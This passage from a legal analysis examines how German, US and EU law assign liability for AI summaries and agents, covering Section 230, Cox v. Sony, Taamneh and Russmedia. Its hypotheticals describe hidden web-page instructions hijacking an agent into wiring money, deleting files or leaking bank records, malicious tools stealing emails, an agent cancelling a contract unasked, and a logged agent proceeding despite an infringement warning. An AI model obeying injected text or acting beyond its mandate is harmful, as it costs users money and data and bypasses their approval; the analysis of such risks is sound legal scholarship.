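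Vetrugno sees the German rulings as converging and expects companies to be held responsible for whatever their generative systems produce. He mentions a Hamburg decision about a claim that a chatbot made up, and one from the higher regional court in Hamm that found a similar duty in unfair competition law. But he does not mention Berlin, which makes the rulings seem more consistent than they are. The Hamm court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, so that case may produce the first ruling with authority over all the others.

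### When the falsehood was already on the page

The Munich and Aachen cases mainly concerned mistakes that Google's systems had introduced, often by mixing up two people or companies. If an agent instead accurately summarises a false page, the second reason in the Munich judgment no longer applies, because the false statement has an outside author. The third reason is weaker, because the victim can sue that author. The author may be anonymous, abroad or penniless, but the Munich court was worried about victims who had no legal claim against anyone, which is a more serious gap than a claim that is hard to enforce.

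The argument about checking is also weaker when a summary accurately repeats a lie. The Munich court thought it fair to hold Google responsible because Google could compare each summary with its sources. Google would detect an invented link between two companies that way, but not a lie in the sources themselves. To find the lie, Google would have to investigate the facts, which the Federal Court did not expect of search engines in 2018.

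This leaves the first reason, that the words and structure are the company's own. The judgment offers some support for the view that this is enough. Several of the banned claims, such as the one about customers who had paid and still received demands, may have come from real customer reviews. LG München I held that Google could not shift responsibility to the reviewers, because it had used their complaints to write statements whose wording did not appear in the reviews.

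Building a general rule on this passage would be risky, because it is a single sentence in an interim judgment about overviews that also contained a good deal of invented material, and Google had been warned. Taken literally, it would make every paraphrase the company's own statement, including "some customers complain of late refunds" when some customers have complained of exactly that. The Berlin court's approach has the opposite fault. If users always understand that an AI summary is other people's content, a company could turn an anonymous rumour into a confident "yes" and still be treated as if it had only provided a list of links.

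A better test would be whether the rewriting changed what an ordinary reader would believe. A summary can do this without inventing a fact, by presenting one angry review as what a business "is known for" or by leaving out the source's own doubts. American courts similarly consider whether a service materially contributed to what made the content unlawful. German courts have not adopted this test, but it would explain why the "yes" in Munich seems worse than the list of perfumes in Berlin.

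### One false page, three results

Suppose the letting agency and the builder from the earlier example are in Germany. The agency has ordered a €10,000 roof repair. Its manager asks an AI agent to look into the builder, and the agent finds a web page with a false claim that he was convicted of fraud.

**The agent quotes the page.** It copies the sentence in quotation marks, names the website and links to it. This resembles an ordinary search result with a short extract, so the company behind the orchestrator could argue that it only has to act after a specific complaint about an obvious violation. That argument is good but not certain to succeed, because the agent selected the sentence from everything it read. If the manager had asked whether the builder was a criminal, a lone quotation would look very much like an answer. The company also could not call itself a conduit under Article 4,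 because it selected the information, so it would have to rely on the German rulings on search engines for protection.

**The agent restates the claim.** It writes, "The builder has a conviction for fraud." This is an unqualified statement in the system's own words. Under the Munich reasoning, the builder could probably get an order against it, at least once he had complained and checks like Google's had failed to correct it. Under the Berlin reasoning he might not, if the manager would understand the sentence as a summary of a website. Damages would be harder to get because German law generally requires at least negligence. The builder could argue that an orchestrator should quote serious accusations and name their source instead of adopting them. This precaution would take almost no effort and wouldn't require anyone to find out whether the accusations were true.

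He would also have to choose a defendant. In the Google cases, one company offered the service and controlled the AI. Natali Helberger, a law professor in Amsterdam whose analysis PPC Land reported, treats that sole control as a separate argument. With an agent, one company may have trained the model while another wrote the instructions that tell it how to summarise. The second company resembles Google more closely, because it offers the service to the user and can change the wording of its answers. A more basic problem is that the builder may never see the summary, and so may not know there is anything to complain about. The Aachen doctor's colleague could run the same search as everyone else, whereas an agent's report may go to one manager.

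The agent cancels the order by emailing the builder that the agency no longer wants the repair, without giving a reason. Defamation law has little bearing on this email because it doesn't accuse him of anything. The safe harbours don't fit either, since they cover liability for other people's information and the agent sent this message in the agency's own name. None of these German rulings involved a system that acted on what it had read.

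The builder would rely on his contract. A customer in Germany can generally cancel building work at any time, but still owes the agreed price minus what the builder saves by not doing the job. If he saves €6,000 on materials and labour, the agency owes him €4,000. A false report of a conviction does not give the agency good cause to cancel without paying for unfinished work, though a real conviction might have. The agency might recover the €4,000 from the orchestrator's company, depending on their contract and on whether the agent should have asked before cancelling. An approval box could have shown the manager the accusation and its source, and answering it would have taken one click. The manager might still have believed the page, but he would have made the decision himself and could have phoned the builder first.

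## Section 230 and whether an agent's output is someone else's content

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 usually lets a company in the United States ignore complaints about an accusation if it merely carries someone else's words. In Germany, a builder whom an AI summary falsely accuses of fraud can probably get a court order against it once he has complained. Section 230 protects a company only for content that someone else provided, but an agent rewrites much of what it reads and acts on some of it. An American court would therefore have to decide whether the agent's words still count as someone else's, and whether a claim about an action concerns content at all.

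### What the statute protects

Section 230, titled *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material* in the U.S. Code, bars courts from treating the provider or user of an "interactive computer service" as the publisher or speaker of information from "another information content provider" (subsection (c)(1)). Subsection (f)(3) defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. The law therefore protects a website when a user posts a libel on it, but not when the website's own staff help write the libel, even if the user wrote most of it.

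Unlike the European safe harbour for hosts, this protection does not end when the company learns of the content. In July 2025 a California court protected a website that had refused to remove accusations even though their author had agreed to it, according to *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions*, on Eric Goldman's blog. Goldman is a law professor who generally favours a broad reading of Section 230. The statute's exceptions include federal criminal law and intellectual property, so copyright claims come under the separate notice-and-takedown procedure.

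Subsection (f)(4) defines an "access software provider" as someone who supplies software that handles content in any of a long list of ways. Congress wrote the list in 1996, but it describes much of what an agent's software does when a letting agency's manager asks about a builder.

| Words in the definition | What the agent's software does |
|---|---|
| "filter, screen, allow, or disallow" | Blocks a page that a security service has flagged |
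| "pick, choose, analyze, or digest" | Selects three pages about the builder and condenses them |
| "transmit, receive, display, forward, cache, search, subset, organize, reorganize, or translate" | Runs the search, passes the results to the model and emails the summary to the manager |

An access software provider counts as an interactive computer service only if it gives multiple users access to a server. An orchestrator that sends prompts to a model on a company's servers would normally meet this condition, but one that runs on a single laptop along with its model might not.

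Section 230 protects a defendant that meets the definition only if the claim is based on information from another content provider and treats the defendant as the publisher or speaker of that information. A company that supplies software to digest content can still be partly responsible for creating the digest.

The list gives some help to a company whose agent writes summaries. Congress would have had little reason to include "digest" if every company that digested content lost the protection. It also included "translate", which means putting content entirely into new words. New wording alone therefore seems a poor reason to call the output the company's own, though nothing on the list resembles making up a fact.

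### How much help makes a co-author

In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com*, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled on a website that matched people who wanted to share a home. The website required users to answer discriminatory questions about themselves. According to *Section 230 After ‘@Grok Is This True?’* (Villanueva, 2026), the court denied the website Section 230 protection for the resulting profiles because it had materially contributed to what was allegedly illegal about them. The court did protect the website for its open-ended "Additional Comments" box, since the website had not told users what to write there.

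Under this test, the help must contribute to whatever makes the content unlawful. The judges explained that a website could correct the spelling of a user's message and keep its protection, but would lose it by deleting the word "not" from a message saying that someone did not steal an artwork. An agent could easily make a similar change by accident, such as dropping "allegedly" when it summarizes a page.

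### EZ Lynk and the makers of unlawful software

The closest American case to a dispute over a tool platform involves EZ Lynk, which sold a device used on diesel trucks. The device plugs into a vehicle's diagnostic port and connects, through a phone app, to an online service. Owners used it to install "tunes", software that reprograms the vehicle. Other companies and individuals wrote the tunes with a free program that EZ Lynk supplied, and stored them on EZ Lynk's servers. Many were "delete tunes", which disable emissions controls. In March 2021 the US government sued EZ Lynk and its founders for selling a "defeat device", which the Clean Air Act forbids.

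A trial judge dismissed the main claim in 2024 because third parties had created the delete tunes and EZ Lynk had only made them available. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, overturned that decision on 20 August 2025 in *United States v. EZ Lynk*. It relied on allegations that the company had shown its system to two tune makers, PPEI and GDP Tuning, and worked with them before its launch. PPEI also helped run EZ Lynk's Facebook group, where drivers got help with installing delete tunes. The judges thought it reasonable to infer that EZ Lynk had deliberately courted the makers of delete tunes so that their products would work on its system. If so, it had "directly and materially contributed" to the unlawful software, even though it wrote none of it.

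The court compared EZ Lynk with two companies that had lost Section 230 protection in earlier cases. One had paid researchers to obtain confidential phone records, which it then sold. The other was an advertising network that recruited and paid marketers with fake news sites and advised them on what to edit. EZ Lynk's alleged contribution was smaller, since the opinion mentions no payments to the tune makers. The judges also wrote that both tune makers "went on to create" delete tunes, so it is unclear whether EZ Lynk knew what they would make when it first approached them.

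Eric Goldman asks on his blog whether the ruling would apply to every app store, since all of them help developers make compatible products. McBrien (2025) welcomed the ruling in *Sanity Prevails*, on behalf of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group. Goldman's worry is reasonable given how little the court required. However, the court's reasoning depended on EZ Lynk having encouraged what made the tunes unlawful. The MCP project publishes one standard for all tool makers and does not encourage malicious tools in particular. The company behind an orchestrator would look more like EZ Lynk if it invited a known seller of stolen personal data to build a tool and helped get it working.

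The ruling decided only that the case could continue. At that stage the judges had to assume the allegations were true, and they noted that evidence might later refute them. No court tested the evidence, because the two sides filed jointly to dismiss the case on 10 July 2026, according to Pickup Truck Talk's *DOJ Drops EZ Lynk Diesel Tuner Lawsuit After 5-Year Legal Fight* (2026).

The judges also left open whether software counts as "information" under Section 230. They noted that two other appeals courts had applied the statute to harmful programs. One protected AOL after a chatroom user posted a program designed to disrupt other people's computers, and the other protected Apple over a malicious app in its App Store. If the victims of a malicious tool sued a registry such as npm or ClawHub, it could cite both cases to argue that it had only published someone else's software, and that failing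 to remove an item is a publisher's decision. So a duty to remove malicious tools would probably need a new federal law, because Section 230 overrides conflicting state laws.

### Is newly written text still someone else's?

Those who favour protecting generated text often compare the service to a pipe. *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) says that someone who owns a pipe and only transports water is not responsible for the water's quality. Courts have mostly extended Section 230's protection to services that also choose which content to show, such as Facebook when it recommends users' posts. The law firm cites *Twitter v. Taamneh* for the same idea, but the Supreme Court decided that case without applying Section 230. The firm is less sure about services that add content of their own, and warns that summaries and chatbot answers may fall outside the protection.

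Some scholars would extend the protection further. The Regulatory Review's *Section 230 and AI-Driven Platforms* summarises an article by Louis Shaheen, who reads the statute as shielding AI companies because their models' outputs come from users' prompts and other people's material. He thinks such broad immunity would be harmful, however, and would reserve it for companies that take steps to prevent harm. Veronica Arias argues that the company is not the speaker, since all the content comes from third parties.

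The argument that a model's output is someone else's content because the model was trained on other people's words would also apply to human authors, who learn to write the same way. An agent is more like a pipe for other people's content when it summarises a particular web page, since somebody else clearly wrote that page and a reader can check it.

*This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* (Brown, 2026) reports that Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230 as a congressman, said in 2023 that it "will not be a defense" when ChatGPT creates the disputed content. A legislator's later opinion does not bind a court, but Cox's fits the statute's words "in whole or in part". The law professor Eugene Volokh has warned that immunity for an AI system's libels would leave the victim with nobody to sue. The Munich court had the same concern about Google's AI Overviews. In America too, that concern carries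 less weight when the agent accurately repeated a web page.

Villanueva distinguishes hosting AI content from generating an answer about it. If someone makes a fake war image with another company's software and posts it on X, then X is only a host and has its strongest claim to protection. If another user asks X's built-in chatbot, Grok, whether the image is real, X's own system generates the answer. X could still call Grok a neutral tool if it only pointed to news reports. That would be harder to argue if Grok's answer was that the image is real, because X would be supplying the words users were meant to rely on.

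Villanueva considers *Henderson v. The Source for Public Data* a useful precedent. In that case, another appeals court held that Section 230 did not bar claims over errors that a company allegedly introduced when processing public records.

An agent that confused the builder with a convicted namesake would be in much the same position as the company in *Henderson*. If it returned only a list of links, it would resemble an ordinary search engine, which an Illinois court protected as recently as October 2025. A faithful paraphrase is harder to classify. Suppose the agent writes, "The builder has a conviction for fraud," and the page made the same claim in different words. The accusation still came from the page, so under the material-contribution test the company should keep its protection unless the agent turned a doubtful claim into a certain one. With the company protected, the builder would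 have to pursue the website's author, even if the company had ignored his complaint.

Each company in the chain might also try to blame the next. The orchestrator's company could say that the words came from "another" content provider, the model developer. The letting agency could say the same if it forwarded the summary unchanged, since Section 230 protects users as well as providers. The agency would have the better argument, because the orchestrator's company writes instructions that shape the summary and so may be responsible for it "in part".

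The agency would have to be careful about adding anything. In 2025 a federal judge in Missouri let claims go ahead against two state senators who had added their own comments when reposting a false accusation about a shooting. A post on Eric Goldman's blog also concludes that Section 230 did not cover the comments, but expresses doubt that one of them was unlawful.

### What the courts have decided so far

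The closest ruling on generated text came in *Bouck v. Meta*, from a federal court in California on 24 March 2026. Investors who had lost money on a Chinese penny stock sued over fraudulent adverts on Facebook and Instagram. They alleged that the scammers had used Advantage+ Creative, a Meta tool that generates more text and images from an advertiser's message. Meta argued that its tools were neutral, but Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss the case under Section 230. *Meta’s AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* (2026), a post on Tushnet's blog, reports his reasoning that the statute lets a service structure the information users provide, but not create the information itself. He accepted that the scammers had inspired the wording, but held that it "is still the creation of Meta".

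On the same day, the judge dismissed a companion case, *Suddeth v. Meta*, in which the plaintiffs complained only that Meta's algorithms had spread the adverts. *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, suggests that *Bouck* could mean that Section 230 covers a model's verbatim copies but not anything new it generates. That reading may be too broad. The investors alleged that Meta's tool had generated some of the false statements itself, so the judge did not have to consider a model that only rephrased someone else's statements.

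A company that loses Section 230 protection can still win on other grounds. On 11 June Seeborg dismissed *Bouck* under a federal law that bars many state-law claims about securities fraud. The investors had brought their case within that law by arguing that Meta had helped to write the false adverts.

Other defendants have not relied on Section 230. One is Google, which the conservative activist Robby Starbuck sued over 22 statements from its AI products, including false claims that women had accused him of sexual assault. In seeking dismissal, Google argued that Starbuck had failed to show damages, publication to anyone else, or "actual malice", which means knowing that a statement is false or recklessly disregarding whether it is. On 24 July, the Delaware judge, Adams (2026), refused to dismiss the case, *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*.

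Tran (2026), in *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?*, suggests a reason for such caution. AI companies would like courts to treat their models' outputs as constitutionally protected speech and the companies themselves as protected services. If they tested this position and a court ruled that the outputs were not speech, they could lose both protections. OpenAI did not need to take that risk in *Walters v. OpenAI*, which it won on ordinary defamation grounds. Tran also wrote in April that nobody had materially raised Section 230 in a case about AI-generated text, but Meta had done so in *Bouck*.

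In August 2026, Crowell & Moring still described whether Section 230 protects generative AI outputs as an issue of first impression, meaning that no court had settled it. Lawsuits over sexual images that Grok allegedly made from real people's photographs may lead to an answer. *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits* (Miller, 2026) describes one brought by three teenagers from Tennessee. Congress could also settle the question. In 2023, two senators proposed excluding generative AI from Section 230.

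### When the agent acts

Suppose a hidden instruction on the builder's web page makes the agent wire the letting agency's money to a stranger or delete the agency's files. The agency suffered the loss because software carried out a command, not because someone read a false statement and believed it, so a claim for the loss does not obviously treat anyone as a publisher.

In a related case, *Lemmon v. Snap*, the Ninth Circuit considered a Snapchat filter that let users display their speed on a photo or video. After a fatal high-speed crash, the parents of two of the boys who died sued Snap, alleging that the filter encouraged dangerous driving. The court held that Section 230 did not bar the claim, because the parents were suing Snap as the designer of an unsafe product. Snap could have made the product safer without changing or removing anything users had posted.

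The same reasoning would help the agency if it argued that the orchestrator should have asked for approval before sending money, because the company could add an approval box without removing anything from anyone's website. The agency would have a weaker case if it argued that the orchestrator should have found and removed the hidden instruction, because that sounds like a complaint that the company failed to screen other people's content. Calling the missing filter a design defect might not be enough. Eric Goldman's blog reports that in October 2025 a California court rejected similar arguments in a case claiming that Apple should have designed its products to detect known images of child abuse.

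Two rulings about Airbnb, issued 11 days apart in 2025, show how fine this distinction can be. New Orleans required the company to check that a property was registered before taking a booking. A federal judge in Louisiana held that this regulated Airbnb's conduct as a booking agent and left it free to list any property. But a judge in Nevada sided with Airbnb against a county that required it to verify and monitor listings. Goldman rejects the Louisiana court's reasoning, and Airbnb might well find it easiest to comply by removing unregistered listings. The two duties are easier to separate for an agent, since the orchestrator can let the model read a page and still refuse to make a payment.

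The orchestrator's company would probably rely on the AOL case, in which Section 230 protected AOL even though the program also did its damage by making a computer do something. But AOL only passed the program on, and the program did not run on AOL's systems. An orchestrator carries out the command itself, which is a good reason to treat it differently.

Some of an agent's actions do count as publishing. If the hidden text made the agent email the fraud accusation to the builder's other customers, he would sue for defamation, and the company could again argue that someone else wrote the words. If the agent attached the agency's bank records to the same email, the agency could object to the disclosure no matter who wrote the accusation. Section 230 might then protect the company against the builder's claim but not the agency's.

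## Cox v. Sony and Twitter v. Taamneh: how much knowledge is enough

Section 230 does not cover copyright claims, and it may not cover an agent's actions. Even without its protection, a company is liable for a stranger's wrong only if the victim shows that the company was itself careless or is secondarily liable for the stranger's conduct. Secondary liability often depends on what the company knew, but two recent US Supreme Court rulings gave that knowledge less weight than many lower courts had.

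### More than 163,000 notices

Cox Communications sells internet access to American homes and businesses. In 2013 and 2014, Sony and other record companies sent Cox more than 163,000 notices alleging that its subscribers were sharing music illegally, according to law professor Tyler Ochoa's *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (2026). The notices identified subscribers only by IP address, the number assigned to an internet connection.

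Cox had a 13-strike policy that began with polite requests to stop and was supposed to end with closing the account. In those two years it closed 32 accounts for repeated infringement, about one for every 5,100 notices, and hundreds of thousands for unpaid bills. Cox had already lost its copyright safe harbour in an earlier case because of this record.

Stohr (2026) reports in *Cox Wins US Court Ruling Curbing Music Copyright Suits* that a jury in Alexandria, Virginia, found in 2019 that Cox had wilfully enabled the copying. The jury awarded just under $100,000 for each of 10,017 works, a total of $1 billion.

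The jury had found Cox liable for both vicarious and contributory infringement. A company is vicariously liable if it profits directly from infringement it has the right and ability to stop, even if it doesn't know about the infringement. The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected the vicarious finding in 2024 because subscribers paid Cox the same flat fee whether or not they infringed. Contributory infringement, as lower courts then understood it, meant knowingly making a material contribution to someone else's infringement. The Fourth Circuit upheld the contributory finding, since Cox had kept serving subscribers it expected to infringe again because it didn't want to lose their fees. The court ordered a new trial on damages.

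The Supreme Court reversed that decision on 25 March 2026. SCOTUSblog's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026) records the vote as 9–0, but only seven justices agreed on the reasons.

### What the majority required besides knowledge

Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for the majority that a service provider is liable for a user's infringement "only if it intended that the provided service be used for infringement". A copyright owner can prove that intent in two ways.

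One way is to show that the company induced infringement by actively encouraging it through specific acts. In *Grokster* (2005), the makers of file-sharing software had tried to attract former users of Napster, a service that had closed after a copyright lawsuit. The other way is to show that the company tailored its service to infringement, so that it has no substantial or commercially significant lawful use. Sony itself won under this test in 1984, when the Supreme Court decided a case that film studios had brought over its Betamax video recorder, because people could lawfully record a programme to watch later.

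Internet access has lawful uses, and Cox had never promoted illegal copying. The majority also counted Cox's warnings, suspensions and terminations in its favour. Cox closed only 32 accounts, but the test is whether it encouraged infringement, and a weak effort to discourage infringement does not count as encouragement.

Ochoa objects that the majority ignored the difference between a product and a service. Sony had no further contact with people who bought its video recorders and could not tell which of them would infringe, whereas an internet provider has a continuing relationship with its customers and can learn which accounts are infringing. His objection applies even more strongly to the company behind an orchestrator, because its software handles every tool call.

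Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but would have kept other kinds of secondary liability, including aiding and abetting. Aiding and abetting also requires intent, but a court can sometimes infer intent when someone acts knowing that a result is substantially certain. Cox did not know enough to support that inference. Three notices about one house would suggest that someone would infringe again over its connection, but that person might be a neighbour with the Wi-Fi password. Cox also served universities, hospitals and smaller internet providers, where one connection could have thousands of users.

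The disagreement would matter to a tool registry. Anyone who read Koi's report on postmark-mcp, the email tool with a hidden recipient, knew which package was stealing emails and what the next copy would do. If a registry confirmed such a report and kept distributing the tool, Sotomayor's approach would let a court infer intent. Under the majority's approach, the registry would still not have induced anything, and the registry has obvious lawful uses.

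However, the majority was interpreting copyright law, and other areas of law have their own rules. Ochoa points to trademark law, where a supplier is liable if it keeps supplying someone it "knows or has reason to know" is infringing. Postmark might use that rule against a registry that ignored its complaint about a tool bearing its name, unless courts extend *Cox* to trademarks. The businesses whose emails leaked could not use it, because they don't own the name.

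*Cox* also did not change the law on vicarious liability. If a tool sold pirated music, a registry that took a commission on each sale would be more likely to be held vicariously liable than one that charged every developer the same fee.

The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) expects the Cox ruling to make it harder to sue AI companies when users infringe copyright with the companies' products. The ruling would not protect a company that did the copying itself. If an agent copies a protected report while researching a builder, a court would first have to decide who did the copying.

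### The nightclub attack and the social networks

In 2017 a gunman acting for ISIS killed Nawras Alassaf and 38 other people at a nightclub in Istanbul. Alassaf's family sued Facebook, Twitter and Google under an American law against aiding and abetting terrorism. The family alleged that the companies knew ISIS was using their platforms to recruit and raise money, recommended its posts to likely supporters and did too little to remove them.

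In *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. The justices accepted that the companies knew they played some part in ISIS's activities. But the family had to show that the companies had consciously and culpably helped with the attack itself, and nobody alleged that the gunman had planned it on their platforms. The companies had given ISIS no special treatment, and their algorithms matched its posts with interested users as they did with all other content.

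Courts weigh knowledge and assistance together, so strong evidence of one can make up for weaker evidence of the other. In *Taamneh*, the assistance was remote and consisted mainly of failing to stop ISIS from using the platforms. According to the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism*, the Court was "leery" of imposing liability "for mere passive nonfeasance". If inaction were enough, any communications company could be liable for any crime merely because it knew criminals used its service.

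Under the ruling, a helper can still be liable without knowing every detail of the crime, and sometimes for other foreseeable wrongs committed along with it. The family also alleged that Google had reviewed ISIS videos and shared advertising revenue with the group. That claim failed because the family did not specify how much money was involved or what the videos contained. A victim who could show that a registry had reviewed a particular malicious tool and taken a large share of its earnings would have a better case.

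### Four states of knowledge

*Taamneh* concerned a terrorism statute, but the Court relied on the general law of aiding and abetting, so the ruling is a useful guide to aiding-and-abetting claims over stolen emails or money. A victim who sues for negligence doesn't have to show that the company meant to help anyone.

| What the company knows | Secondary liability | Ordinary negligence |
|---|---|---|
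| Injections happen in general | Almost never enough | Makes the danger foreseeable, so basic precautions may be necessary |
| One class of tool is exposed | Rarely enough | Strong evidence if there was an inexpensive fix |
| A specific tool is malicious | May be enough for aiding and abetting, but not for contributory copyright infringement | Very strong evidence if the company had time to act |
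| Little, because it designed its product to avoid learning | Counts as knowledge only if the company was wilfully blind | Little help to the company, since what it should have known also counts |

**General knowledge.** When Koi audited the ClawHub registry in February 2026, about 12% of its skills were malicious. A user who had installed ten at random would have had about a 72% chance of getting at least one malicious skill. Anyone who read the audit could be almost certain that some users would be harmed. But Sony could be just as certain that some owners of its video recorders would infringe copyright. Knowing the overall rate doesn't connect a company to any particular theft. In a negligence case, the same rate would be important evidence because it would help justify the cost of scanning.

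A company may know that one kind of tool or setting is especially dangerous, as Anthropic did when it labelled an option in its GitHub agent "RISKY". The company is still not knowingly helping any particular wrongdoer. In a negligence claim, however, this knowledge helps a victim more than a general awareness of injections would, because it points to a precaution, such as a safer sample configuration. Constructive knowledge has the most effect here, since a company that missed the danger might fare no better if researchers had already published warnings that others in its position were reading.

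How much a report proves depends on what is in it. The record companies' notices linked an alleged infringement only to an IP address, whereas Koi's report identified the line of code that stole the emails. If an orchestrator's company confirmed such a report and its software kept starting the tool for every email, the company could not easily describe itself as passive.

Even so, a company that leaves a report unread in a queue is probably careless rather than complicit. Cline's failure to act on a private warning about its agent therefore fits negligence much better than aiding and abetting. The case would be different if managers confirmed that a tool was stealing emails and kept it because it earned them a commission.

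The law can treat wilful blindness as knowledge. In *Global-Tech* (2011), a patent case that Ochoa discusses, the Supreme Court held that a defendant is wilfully blind if it believes there is a high probability that a fact exists and takes deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. Recklessness and negligence are not enough. The defendant in that case had copied a competitor's deep fryer, then asked a lawyer to check for patents without mentioning the copying.

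A registry that never scans its tools would probably not meet these conditions. If it believes that 12% of them are malicious, it still believes that any given tool is probably safe. Its legal risk would be greater if a scanner had matched one tool to known malware and staff had turned off the alerts for that tool before anyone could investigate. Not keeping customers' prompts is a different case, because there is a good privacy reason for it.

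After *Cox*, even proof of wilful blindness would not help a copyright plaintiff much. Wilful blindness can only substitute for knowledge, and Cox escaped contributory liability despite what it knew.

### Russmedia: a duty before anyone complains

European data-protection law can make a company responsible for harmful content before it knows about it. On 1 August 2018, someone posted an advertisement on the Romanian marketplace publi24.ro that falsely offered a woman's sexual services and included her photographs and telephone number. She complained, and the site's owner, Russmedia Digital, removed it within an hour, but other websites had already copied it.

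A Romanian court awarded her €7,000. A second court reversed the award because it considered Russmedia a mere host, and a third asked the Court of Justice of the European Union for guidance. *Judgment of the Court in Case C-492/23* (2025), the Court's press release on its 2 December decision, explains that the marketplace was a "controller" of the personal data in the advertisement, which means the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) makes it responsible for how those data are used. *The CJEU's Russmedia Judgment* (Korpisaari, 2026) notes that a marketplace may share this role with the user who posted the advertisement.

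A marketplace must therefore identify advertisements containing sensitive data, such as details of someone's sex life, before it publishes them. It must then check whether the advertiser is the person described or has that person's explicit consent. If neither is true, it must refuse the advertisement unless another exception applies. It must also take measures to prevent other sites from copying sensitive advertisements. The safe harbour for hosts does not remove any of these duties.

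Russmedia acted within an hour of learning about a specific item, an almost perfect response by American standards. But its duty began before publication, so acting quickly afterward could not satisfy it. Wilson Sonsini's *CJEU Rules on Online Marketplaces Liability for User Content Under the GDPR* (2025) describes the judgment as a departure from long-standing case law on hosts.

heise online's *The Russmedia ruling of the ECJ* illustrates the change with an insulting comment. Under the Digital Services Act, a platform has to delete the insult only after learning of it. If the comment also names the victim and mentions their political views, *Russmedia* would require the platform to catch it before publication. This assumes that the ruling extends from marketplaces to other platforms, and Woods (2025) reports disagreement about how far it does.

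The Court's reasoning could plausibly apply to a public AI search summary, because the company publishes it to anyone who asks. A report that an agent sends to one letting agency's manager is less like an advertisement, and the Court emphasised that the marketplace had made the data available to internet users. But the GDPR also covers processing other than publication, so the company behind the agent could still be a controller with other duties.

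The builder's false fraud conviction would also raise a slightly different issue, since the GDPR covers criminal records in a separate article. A claim that he was an alcoholic would be closer to *Russmedia*, because the GDPR puts health in the same category of sensitive data as sex life.

The duty is demanding, but an agent could meet part of it. An orchestrator that can't verify a claim about a builder could still detect that a summary mentions a named person's health, and leave that detail out unless the task requires it. Getting consent would be much harder, because the agent has no relationship with the builder or with whoever wrote the page.

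### Can logs show what a company knew?

In an American lawsuit, the victim would still need evidence of what the company knew, and much of an agent's work happens without anyone watching. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, propose using the system's design and records to infer the state of mind of the people responsible for it. They do not want the law to treat AI as a person. Their method uses three kinds of evidence:

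- The goals that developers built into the system are evidence of what they intended.
- The system's predictions and warnings are evidence of what they could foresee.
- Its safeguards are evidence of how much care they took.

Mukherjee and Chang's main example is an agent called CreatorBot. A user asks it for a report on market trends, and it launches other agents that copy protected material. Suppose the developer had rewarded CreatorBot mainly for collecting data quickly, and internal tests had shown that it tended to infringe copyright. Suppose also that its log contained a warning that a source probably involved infringement, followed by a note that it was proceeding anyway. Mukherjee and Chang would then place most of the responsibility on the developer. A user who deliberately told the agent to get around a competitor's access restrictions would bear much more of it than one who made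 an innocent request.

The proposal is most convincing for negligence. A company that builds a warning system and ignores its warnings can hardly claim the harm was unforeseeable. Courts already treat manufacturers' internal risk reports as evidence of foreseeability. The proposal would also have been fair to the orchestrators that ran postmark-mcp, since their logs contained no sign of the theft.

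A scanner's warning is weaker evidence that someone knew of a particular wrong. Suppose one tool call in 10,000 is malicious, and a scanner flags 90% of the malicious calls and 1% of the harmless ones. A million calls would produce 90 correct warnings and about 10,000 false ones. Fewer than one warning in 100 would be correct, so a warning would not show that anyone knew of a theft.

It could still show carelessness. If a successful attack costs $100,000, the expected loss from a flagged call is about $900, which easily justifies asking the user to approve the call.

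Mukherjee and Chang also suggest that a developer should not be able to claim ignorance of risks described in its model's training data. They admit that courts would have to work out the limits, but the idea seems too broad even as a starting point. A model trained on much of the internet has processed text about nearly every known danger, so nearly every danger would count as known to its developer. A warning about a particular tool call is much better evidence of knowledge, if it reached someone who could act on it. A log on a customer's laptop, for example, may never have reached the developer.

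The article is dated 4 March 2026, three weeks before *Cox*, and its copyright analysis now needs revision. It treats specific knowledge as a route to contributory liability, but the *Cox* majority requires inducement or a service tailored to infringement. The article also says that CreatorBot's design could help prove inducement, although it describes the developer's choice of reward as suggesting recklessness. A developer can want data quickly without wanting people to infringe copyright. Another of the article's examples, a reward for defeating copyright protections, would be much better evidence of intent.

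### Does the law reward not looking?

If logs can prove that a company knew about harmful content, the company may keep fewer logs or stop scanning tools. Prodigy would likewise have been safer from liability if it had not screened its forum.

*Cox* does not create quite this incentive, because the majority held that knowledge alone is not enough for contributory liability. An internet provider that investigates infringement therefore takes on little extra risk of such liability, but it also gains little by acting on what it finds. Sotomayor warned that providers no longer face a realistic prospect of secondary liability "regardless of what they know about their users' activity". Ochoa expects companies that host material to keep their takedown procedures anyway, because they can still face direct or vicarious claims.

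Companies have a stronger incentive to remain ignorant where specific knowledge can make them liable, as in aiding and abetting. The doctrine of wilful blindness applies only to the more blatant cases.

Negligence deals with the problem better because failing to look can be careless. A registry could not defend itself by saying it had never run an inexpensive scan that would have found the theft. But the victim would have to prove that the scan would have found it, which is difficult if the registry kept no copy of the tool or record of what it did. Mukherjee and Chang would count missing tests and weak safeguards against the developer. It would make sense to treat missing records the same way when they would have been easy to keep.

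For many disputes, it would be enough for those records to show which version of a tool ran, what instructions the model sent it, which warnings appeared and whether the user approved the action. They need not contain the text of every email. Leaving that text out would weaken a company's privacy excuse for keeping no records, although even a short log can reveal whom someone contacted and when.

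*Russmedia* goes furthest, because a marketplace that must check for sensitive data before publication gains nothing from not looking. But the marketplace has to examine every advertisement, and may reject lawful ones when it can't confirm the advertiser's identity or consent. That may be reasonable when it keeps intimate details off a public website. Checking every page an agent reads would be harder to justify, because nobody else will see most of those pages in the agent's output.

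## Product liability for a chain of components: the EU directive and the AI LEAD Act

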